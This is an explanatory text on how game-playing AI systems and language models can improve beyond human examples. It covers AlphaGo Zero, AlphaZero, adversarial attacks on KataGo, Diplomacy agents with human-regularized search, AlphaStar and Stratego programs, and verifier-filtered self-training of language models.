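A single network receives the position of the stones and produces both move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of the result. Before each move in a self-play game, a tree search uses *p* to decide where to look and *v* to evaluate what it finds, without rollouts. Because the search looks ahead, its choice of move is usually better than the network's first guess. The share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, *π*. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training program then adjusts the network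 to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict who wins. The second is the cross-entropy loss from imitation learning, with the search in place of a human demonstrator. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network a better example to copy, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search runs 1,600 simulations, as in AlphaGo Zero's training. It starts with A, finds that the opponent has a strong reply, and ends up with 400 visits to A, 1,100 to B and 100 to C. The network's training target is now 25%, 69% and 6%. After training on many positions like this one, the network gives B the highest probability before any search, and the next search can use its 1,600 simulations to look for problems further ahead.

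AlphaGo Zero is a kind of imitator, but the search it imitates improves as it does. The proof that a perfect copy performs at the average of its demonstrators doesn't limit it, because each round of search adds information the network lacked about the consequences of moves. The results of finished games also keep the network and the search from reinforcing each other's mistakes, at least in the kinds of position that self-play produces.

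According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), each round of DeepMind's training cycle consisted of 25,000 self-play games, followed by 400 games between the old network and the new one. The new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of those 400 games. The system played 4.9 million games in three days. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reports that it overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, though AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months.

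After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, running on four of Google's TPU chips to its opponent's 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. Training without human games needed far more hardware than playing did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a figure of around 2,000 TPUs for generating the self-play games.

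Search remained important after training. The 40-day version was rated 5185 with search and 3055 when it played its network's most probable move without searching. The network had still learned much of what search could find, since its rating alone was close to the 3144 of the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui, which ran on 176 graphics processors.

### The same design trained on human games

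AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in many ways, so the 100–0 result can't show how much the human games mattered. DeepMind therefore ran a more controlled comparison, which *Neural Networks for Chess* summarises. The researchers trained a network similar in design to AlphaGo Zero's on expert games from KGS and gave it the same kind of search.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
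|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Stronger | Weaker |
| After about 20 hours | Weaker | Stronger |
| Highest rating in this comparison | About 3500 | Over 4000 |
| Predicting human experts' moves | Better throughout | Worse throughout |
| Predicting who won professional games | Better for about 15 hours | Better afterwards |

The self-play network evaluated professional games more accurately than the network trained on human games, but it was worse at predicting which moves people would play. *Neural Networks for Chess* treats this as perhaps better proof of superhuman strength than the match against Lee Sedol, since the network apparently predicted the best move where the human had played a weaker one. The poor move prediction is informative only alongside the self-play network's higher rating, because a beginner would also predict experts' moves badly. The rating gap was 500 points, which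 corresponds to an expected score of about 95% for the stronger network.

With search, the network trained on human games was rated about 600 points above Fan Hui. It had probably surpassed nearly everyone in its training data, but not by imitation alone, since it also learned which player won and could look ahead during play.

The comparison shows that training on human games alone levelled off sooner than self-play, but it doesn't show why. Human moves may have been poor examples for a system approaching that level, or there may have been too few of them. The KGS collection in the 2016 paper contained 160,000 games, about a thirtieth of what AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The comparison also did not test a system that begins with human games and then continues by self-play, which is the case that matters most to developers today.

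### Openings rediscovered and replaced

Over centuries, Go players have worked out joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that they consider fair to both sides. Plaat describes how AlphaGo Zero, starting from random play, found several of them, first a beginner's sequence and later more difficult ones. At one stage it favoured a weak corner move, about ten hours later a better sequence that begins close to the corner, and after that other variations. Some of its eventual strategies were outside traditional Go knowledge.

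The order resembles the one in which people learn joseki, although the system had never seen a human game. This is probably because the system and people were solving the same problem, and simpler solutions are easier to find. Its rediscovery of many human openings is therefore evidence that they were good moves and not merely customs. It abandoned sequences when they stopped winning because its opponents, which were copies of itself, had learned to answer them. Training a model only to imitate human games gives it no such reason to drop a popular opening.

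### Did human data hold AlphaGo back?

Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo Zero was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought the result suggested that reinforcement learning systems can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

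AlphaGo Master makes the contribution of human games less clear. It began with human games, as AlphaGo Lee had, but then improved through the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It won all 60 of its online games against professional players before it played Ke Jie.

| Version | Began with human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3739 |
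| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | No | 5185 |

Master gained 1,119 of the 1,446 Elo points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, so about three-quarters of the improvement came while DeepMind was still starting from human games. AlphaGo Zero needed 21 days to reach Master's level, so it was the weaker program for the first half of its training.

The remaining 327 points may have nothing to do with human games. Master still used rollouts and inputs that people had designed, such as whether a stone could escape a ladder, a chase that runs diagonally across the board. The two programs also differed in network size and training time. Changes like these can have large effects. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) notes that DeepMind got better results from residual blocks, which let signals skip over layers, and from using one network instead of separate policy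 and value networks. Silver and Hassabis say all these differences helped, but they give most of the credit to the new algorithm, which Master also used.

Training on human games could plausibly hold a system back, because the search visits a move roughly in proportion to the probability the network gives it. If people never play a certain move, a network trained on their games gives it almost no probability, so the search rarely tries it and the next network learns to keep the probability low. DeepMind added random noise to the probabilities during self-play so that the search would occasionally try such moves, but a strong bias could persist despite the noise.

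Starting from human games did not confine AlphaGo to moves a human would play. The most famous move of the match against Lee Sedol, move 37 of the second game, surprised the commentators. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports that AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing it at almost zero. The search still chose the move because the resulting positions scored well.

DeepMind's published comparisons indicate that human games were unnecessary for reaching superhuman strength in Go, that they gave a faster start, and that a network trained only on them stopped improving earlier. The comparisons have not shown that starting from human games lowers the level a system can finally reach. To test that, researchers would have to train two systems with the same inputs, network, algorithm and computing budget, one starting from human games and the other from random play, until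 neither improved. DeepMind's published comparisons don't include this experiment.

AlphaGo Zero did not train on human games, but the description "without human knowledge" also needs some qualification. *Leveling the Playing Field* cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who argued that the system was a hybrid of learning and knowledge that people had built in. Its designers supplied the rules, the tree search and a type of network suited to a board where a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. They also used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value.

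### Chess, shogi and games without given rules

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) answered part of this objection with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with almost the same settings for all three. It no longer exploited the symmetry of the board, and it updated one network continuously instead of testing each new one against the old.

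In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 TPUs. Once fully trained, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat Elmo, a leading shogi program, with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so its advantage came from making better choices about which positions to examine. During training, it also found the 12 most common human chess openings and played each of them often.

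In Go, AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. It did not play Master or the 40-day version, which Silver and colleagues say had trained about 100 times as long as AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee. So the result shows that the method works in several games, but not that AlphaZero was DeepMind's strongest Go program.

MuZero, DeepMind's next system, also didn't need people to write down the rules. It learned from experience to predict what would follow from its moves and used those predictions in its search. It still needed a real game that returned a clear and reliable result.

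### Positions that self-play missed

Researchers have found a way to beat programs like AlphaGo's successors, which look unbeatable against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by self-play. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, specifically to beat KataGo, whose network stayed fixed during that training.

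In its most successful strategy, the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the adversary captures the whole ring at once. The attack succeeded even when KataGo ran up to ten million simulations per move. More search probably helps so little because the network also misjudges the ring in the positions it evaluates during the search.

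One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against several superhuman programs. Other programs therefore share KataGo's weakness. It is unclear whether AlphaGo Zero would have lost the same way, because DeepMind never released it.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training between attacker and defender, and a transformer in place of the usual network. New cyclic attacks defeated all three. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move. The developers then added positions from that adversary to the training, and the researchers trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network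 even at 65,536 simulations per move.

The extra training made the attack win less often than it had against the undefended program, but each defence mainly covered the shapes already found. The new adversaries used rings of a different size with different stones inside. These changes hardly affect the correct way to play, and a person can handle them easily.

Self-play trains a system only on positions that its copies create. If no copy ever tries to capture a large ring, the network is unlikely to learn that a ring can be captured. Human games might not have taught it this either, because people seldom build such rings, but a person can count the ring's remaining free points and see the danger even if the pattern is new to them. By Cunningham's standards, KataGo is better overall than the best individual but fails the super-strong test, which requires it to match the best person in every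 position.

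## Why do some games still call for human data?

AlphaZero didn't need human examples in chess, shogi and Go partly because each game has two players and one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers working on games with several players, or with far more possible actions, have often gone back to human data. It can help a system find promising actions, predict what its partners will do, or play in a way that people can follow. More computation can replace human examples for finding promising actions, but so far not for predicting partners.

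### A strategy that is safe against anyone

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Every finite two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, has a strategy with a similar guarantee. When both players use such strategies, neither can do better by changing, and the pair is called an equilibrium. Some games have several equilibria, but it doesn't matter which one a player learns, because they all give the same guarantee.

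Self-play suits these games because a copy of the system tends to exploit any weakness, which training then removes. The system never needs to know how people play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) says that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. Real systems only approximate an equilibrium, which is why KataGo could lose to a program trained specifically to beat it.

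The guarantee fails when players have to cooperate. Suppose two allies must each choose to attack in the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if they choose the same place. Both choosing north and both choosing south are equilibria. Two copies of an agent that train together might settle on south and succeed every time. If people choose north 95% of the time, the same agent will succeed with a human ally only 5% of the time. More self-play won't help, because the agent already plays perfectly with copies of itself. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

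Whether a game calls for human data depends less on the number of players than on their need to coordinate. Self-play has also produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little reason to help one another.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Units can support another player's attack, and players need temporary allies to make progress. In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders per turn.

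*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play with no human data. Useful combinations of orders are so rare that random exploration seldom finds them. In one position, only two of the possible combinations would dislodge a dangerous enemy unit, and a random choice would hit one of them about once in a million tries. DORA searches more efficiently by taking combinations that already look good and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. In a test, this method raised the agent's Elo rating from 927 to 1023.

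DORA's first test was a popular two-player version, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged a score of 73% as France, which players consider much harder. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to beat DORA won at least 85% of its games against it.

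In the seven-player game, a player who does not win outright scores the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. Seven equally good players would therefore average one-seventh, or 14.3%. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
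|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human games | 2.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly when playing among six copies of the other, which suggests that they had learned incompatible ways of cooperating. A difference in strength alone would not explain this, because the stronger player should have done well among six copies of the weaker one. Even two DORAs that differed only in the random numbers used in training could not work together.

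The agent that started from human games used nearly the same learning algorithm as DORA, but it did far better among SearchBots. Human data had apparently led it to an equilibrium closer to the one people play. The agent did best when the researchers kept using the original human-trained network to suggest actions during self-play and stopped training early.

### A penalty for leaving human play

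Starting from human games does not keep an agent close to them, because further self-play can gradually change its conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that applies a continuing penalty instead. Let *τ*(*a*) be the probability that an imitation-trained network gives to action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the action's estimated value, and *π*(*a*) the probability with which the agent will choose it. The agent picks the probabilities that maximise

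Σ *π*(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*))

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the agent's probabilities match the human ones and grows as they move apart. *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This requires *Q*(*a*) − *λ* log(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)) to have the same value, *c*, for every action the agent might choose. Rearranging gives *π*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) exp((*Q*(*a*) − *c*)/*λ*). Because *c* is the same throughout, it only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result is

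*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

Suppose people choose among three actions worth 0, 0.2 and 1.0 with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, so they choose the best action least often.

| Human probability | Value | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.2 | *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 58.0% | 23.5% | under 0.01% |
| 29% | 0.2 | 35.9% | 26.5% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 6.1% | 49.9% | over 99.99% |

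The formula can favour a rare action because *Q* adds information about success that the frequencies of human actions don't contain. Lowering a pure imitator's temperature would instead favour the most common action, which is the worst one here.

piKL can choose an action that people rarely choose, but never one with zero human probability, however valuable it is. If people chose the best action once in a million times, piKL would choose it about 0.01% of the time at *λ* = 0.2 and about 97% of the time at *λ* = 0.05. Neural networks seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero, but the Diplomacy version of piKL considers at most 30 likely actions per player, so it effectively excludes the rest. Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty in reinforcement learning.

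### Stronger play that people still recognise

A program that plays only to win can be hard for people to understand or learn from, even in a game without partners. Jacob and colleagues therefore asked whether an agent could become stronger while still playing recognisably like a human. In chess and Go they used ordinary tree search, which works approximately like the formula above because it favours moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability. They ran 50 simulations per move, guided by networks trained on human games, and varied the weight the search gave to those networks' move probabilities.

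| Network | Human moves predicted without search | With search, at the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, players rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Maia, players rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Maia, players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go network, professional games | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gain in chess grew with the players' strength, from 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, which a network without search imitates poorly. This would also help explain why the strongest Maia model plays below the level of the people it copies.

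With some settings, the search program won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search and also predicted human moves better. But when the search gave too little weight to the human move probabilities, it predicted human moves less accurately than the network alone. The network sampled its moves at temperature 1, so it sometimes blundered, and the search program was not tested against people. The result therefore shows a large improvement over plain imitation, but not superhuman play.

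In the Diplomacy tests, each agent played against six copies of a network trained to imitate humans. One agent, piKL, searches for good moves but is penalized for departing from the imitation network's choices, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. With *λ* at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With *λ* at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty and was about 6% more accurate. A mild penalty therefore made the agent stronger, probably because it predicted the other players better. DORA, which had learned without human data, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

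### Predicting human partners

Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper added the penalty to self-play itself, in an agent called Diplodocus. In each simulated turn, the algorithm draws a random *λ* for every player, so some players follow human habits closely and others mainly pursue the highest score. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with a very small *λ*, 0.0001 after the first turn, so it uses the human data mainly to predict the other players. At that setting, a difference of one percentage point in expected score multiplies an action's odds by *e*¹⁰⁰, and human habits hardly restrict the choice among the candidate actions. At *λ* = 0.1, the value for the most human-like players, the same difference changes the odds by only about a tenth.

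In games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. An agent that started from human-trained networks but had no penalty for departing from human play scored 15%, little better than DORA's 13%. It reached 20% when the researchers kept self-play from changing the network that suggested actions. These agents used the same network design, so the comparison is good evidence that staying close to human play matters more than starting from it.

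Training against pure imitators is not enough either. BRBot, an agent trained to do as well as possible against six copies of the imitation network, scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to BRBot learning to rely on serious mistakes that the network makes more often than people do.

The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

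| Player | Games | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus plays better than the best humans, but they conclude that it plays at least as well as the experts in this group. Three experts reviewed the programs' games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

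Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by private message. It combined a language model trained on messages from human games with planning based on piKL. Meta reported that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. A high rank in this league does not show that Cicero surpassed the best human players.

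Cicero needed human data just to be understood by people. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that an agent that learned to communicate by self-play from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Diplodocus didn't exchange messages, but it had a similar need because people had to be able to read its moves as offers of help or signs of hostility.

### Finding strategies in StarCraft

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. One player's win is the other's loss, so an agent has no partners to predict. DeepMind's AlphaStar nevertheless relied heavily on human data, because good strategies are hard to find by trial and error. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight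 with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often. For aircraft to improve its results, it has to carry out a precise sequence of thousands of decisions, which random variation will almost never produce.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, then trained further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6200. Imitation alone gave it an average rating of 3,699, which was above 84% of ranked players but about 2,500 points below the cutoff for the second set.

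During the reinforcement learning that followed, the researchers penalized AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities differed from the imitator's. They also gave it strategies sampled from human games, such as the first 20 buildings and units a player had built, and sometimes rewarded it for following them. AlphaStar trained against a league of current and past agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. This prevented it from cycling through strategies in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

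The final version was rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three races, above 99.8% of ranked human players. About 90,000 players were ranked, so up to 180 could still have been better.

The researchers measured how much human data contributed in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and limited training. Each row from the third down adds to the one above it.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
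|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from imitation | 1020 |
| With a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1400 |
| With strategies sampled from human games | 1540 |

When the human data served only as a starting point, reinforcement learning added 84 points to the rating reached by imitation. The penalty added another 380. Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent, which was rated 418. This is strong evidence that human data made learning much faster, but a short experiment can't establish that an agent without it would never have caught up.

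Human data also kept AlphaStar's behaviour closer to a person's. The program could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but Vinyals and colleagues say it did not seem to exploit this, because of what it had learned from human games.

### Finding strategies without demonstrations

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, another complex video game, without imitating any human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system trained for ten months and then beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It later won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though this figure includes as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned.

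Dota 2 is a game between teams of five, but OpenAI Five did not need human conventions because copies of a single network controlled all five characters on its team. The copies could develop their own ways of cooperating, as long as they did not have to play alongside people.

Human knowledge still shaped the system in other ways. The developers rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, which they chose using their own knowledge of the game. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items, and allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes. The rewards served some of the same purpose as the recorded games used to train AlphaStar, by indicating which behaviour was promising long before the game ended.

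Programs for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, have managed without such rewards. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned from scratch by self-play and reached the level of human experts without search. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report that a later program, Ataraxos, won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. The games were spread over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

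Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost. Its training also included a KL penalty, but for diverging from a policy that moves pieces at random rather than from human play. In the earlier example, giving all three actions equal starting probabilities would raise the best action's probability from 50% to about 98% at *λ* = 0.2, because human habits would no longer lower it.

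The researchers began with a strong penalty and gradually weakened it. This reduced the cycling between strategies that hidden information tends to cause, and kept the program trying varied moves. When they weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but lost its variety, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Human data may likewise have helped AlphaStar partly by keeping its play varied, which other methods can also do.

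A result from June 2026 supports this in a real-time game. In Generals.io, players expand their territory on a grid while most of the map is hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by self-play, rewarding it only for winning or losing. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This weakens the case that real-time strategy requires human games, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without them, because Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft.

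All these successes came in contests between two sides. Ataraxos's designers also applied its method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and achieved record scores. But a high score for a team of programs does not show that any of them would play well with a person. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Hanabi agents trained by self-play from scratch did badly with human partners. By 2022, attempts to build agents that cooperate well with people without using human data had succeeded only in simplified settings. The rules of a game do not determine which conventions its players will adopt, so an agent has to learn them from people, either from records of their play or by playing with them.

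## How can a model improve by checking its own work?

The rules of a game can be used to score every attempt, however good the player becomes. Most work that people want from language models has no such rules, but some of it has answers that are much easier to check than to produce. For these problems, a model can make many attempts, discard the failures and train on the rest. The remaining answers can be better than the model's average output, and possibly better than those people have written.

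### When checking is easier than producing

To check a completed Sudoku, a person only has to confirm that no row, column or box repeats a number, but filling in the grid may mean trying and abandoning many combinations. Checking stays fast as grids get larger, but nobody knows a method that solves every large puzzle quickly. A mathematician may need only a day to read a proof that took years to find, and a programmer can test a function in seconds. A verifier is any procedure that judges whether an output is correct. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a system can judge solutions and how well it can produce them.

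Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed gains little from seeing a proposed date, because confirming it takes the same knowledge as supplying it. A check can also be easy but incomplete. Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so a faulty program may pass them all.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing one. The gap is computational in puzzles like Sudoku, and aesthetic when people recognise great prose that they could not write. A factual gap resembles the difference between picking a name from a list and recalling it unprompted. To study factual gaps, they trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could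 supply one, and in most cases the gap closed with more training.

The researchers then rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. When asked a direct question, the models switched to the new answer, but when asked to judge whether an answer was correct, they accepted both the old and the new. The researchers had not included any statement that the old answer was now wrong. A model can therefore be poor at verifying facts that have changed.

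### Training on the answers that pass

In the basic procedure, called expert iteration, a model attempts each problem many times and a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt. Ordinary imitation learning then trains the model on the accepted attempts, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero used a version of this procedure in which tree search supplied the better examples.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applied the idea to language models in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the program keeps the solutions that end in the correct answer. When the model gets a question wrong, the program gives it the answer and prompts it to write reasoning that leads there. People still supply the questions and answers, but the model writes the reasoning it learns from.

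A short calculation shows why the selection matters. For a given question, let *r* be 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *a* be the probability that the verifier accepts that attempt. E is the average over the model's attempts. The accuracy of the accepted attempts is then

E[*r* × *a*] / E[*a*] = E[*r*] + Cov(*r*, *a*) / E[*a*]

The covariance, Cov(*r*, *a*), is positive when the verifier accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. Accuracy then rises above E[*r*], the model's existing average, because the verifier adds information about which attempts are correct. If the verifier accepts everything, the covariance is zero and accuracy stays at E[*r*]. The earlier proof about perfect copies covers this case, with the model as its own demonstrator.

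### What happens without a filter

By this calculation, training a model on all its own output should leave it unchanged, but in practice the model can get worse. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which training on unfiltered output degraded models, an effect known as model collapse, and others in which a reliable verifier helped prevent it.

A model trained on its own output can lose rare answers, partly because any training set is finite. Suppose a model gives an unusual but correct answer 1% of the time. There is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 answers won't include it. A model trained only on that sample has no example of the answer, so it becomes rarer still or disappears. Common answers seldom vanish like this, so the output becomes less varied over many rounds. The model also trains on its mistakes in the same way as on its correct answers.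 Keeping human text in the training data slows the loss because the model can relearn rare answers from it.

### How false acceptances limit the gain

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions. The value of the accepted set then depends on how many wrong solutions the verifier lets through. For 10,000 attempts, the numbers are:

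| | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts | Verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong attempts accepted, out of 9,900 | 495 | about 10 |
| Share of accepted attempts that are correct | 15% | 90% |

When wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1, even a verifier that accepts only 5% of the wrong ones would leave 85% of the new training data wrong.

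The relation is simpler in terms of odds, the number of correct attempts for each wrong one. If the verifier accepts a share *t* of correct attempts and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × *t* / *f*

Since *t* cannot exceed 1, filtering can multiply the odds by at most 1/*f*. Accepting every correct attempt instead of 90% of them would raise the share in the first column only from 15% to 17%. Rejecting a correct solution mostly wastes computing time, because the model can make more attempts, but the model learns from any wrong solution that passes.

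Harder problems need a better verifier. If only one in 10,000 of the model's attempts is correct, just 8% of the answers accepted by the stricter verifier in the table will be correct. This matters for surpassing the best humans, because correct answers are likely to be rare among a model's attempts at problems they can't solve.

How much repeating the loop helps depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. If the 5% verifier made its mistakes at random each time, a second round would raise the share of correct answers from 15% to 77%, and a third to 98%. But a verifier that always accepts the same wrong answers adds nothing in the second round, because by then the model mostly produces answers that have already passed and will pass again. Real verifiers fall somewhere between these cases.

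### Language models judging their own answers

Song and colleagues measured how much accuracy models gain by checking their own answers. They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 128 times and then judged each answer, for example by explaining its merits and scoring it out of ten. The gain was the accuracy of the answers that passed this check minus the accuracy of all the answers.

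On school mathematics problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models, even though they could solve some of the problems. To compare the larger models, the researchers divided each gain by the room left for improvement, so that going from 60% to 70% counts as a quarter of the possible gain. With suitable methods of checking, this fraction rose steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's original training. When one model judged another's answers, the gain was larger if the judge was stronger but smaller if the writer was stronger, because a stronger writer's mistakes were harder to spot.

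The Sudoku results were more surprising. On small 4-by-4 puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering its attempts raised this to 25.8%. Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, although checking such a small grid is simple. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training text contained plenty of mathematical checking but little checking of Sudokus. So a task that is easy to check in principle may not be easy for a particular model to check. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones probably do better.

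On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point at every model size. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to judge facts before they can state them, which seems to conflict with this result, but they gave models a mixture of right and wrong candidate answers. Song and colleagues asked each model to judge its own answers, and a model usually rates its own wrong answers as plausible.

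The researchers also ran the full loop on four Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in small and large models. Part of the improvement in the first round came from models learning the required answer format. After further rounds, the models were more often right on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models could not recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

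Combining different checks helped. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.3 points with one method and 2.8 with another, but 7.7 when it kept only the answers that passed both. The odds formula predicts this larger gain when the two methods make different mistakes. If two independent verifiers each accept 5% of wrong answers, only 0.25% of wrong answers will pass both.

### Sharpening what the model already contains

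A model that checks its own work receives no facts from outside. Processing data cannot add information about its source, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, therefore describe self-improvement as making knowledge already in the model easier to reach. This process, which they call sharpening, shifts the model's output towards the answers that the model itself rates most highly.

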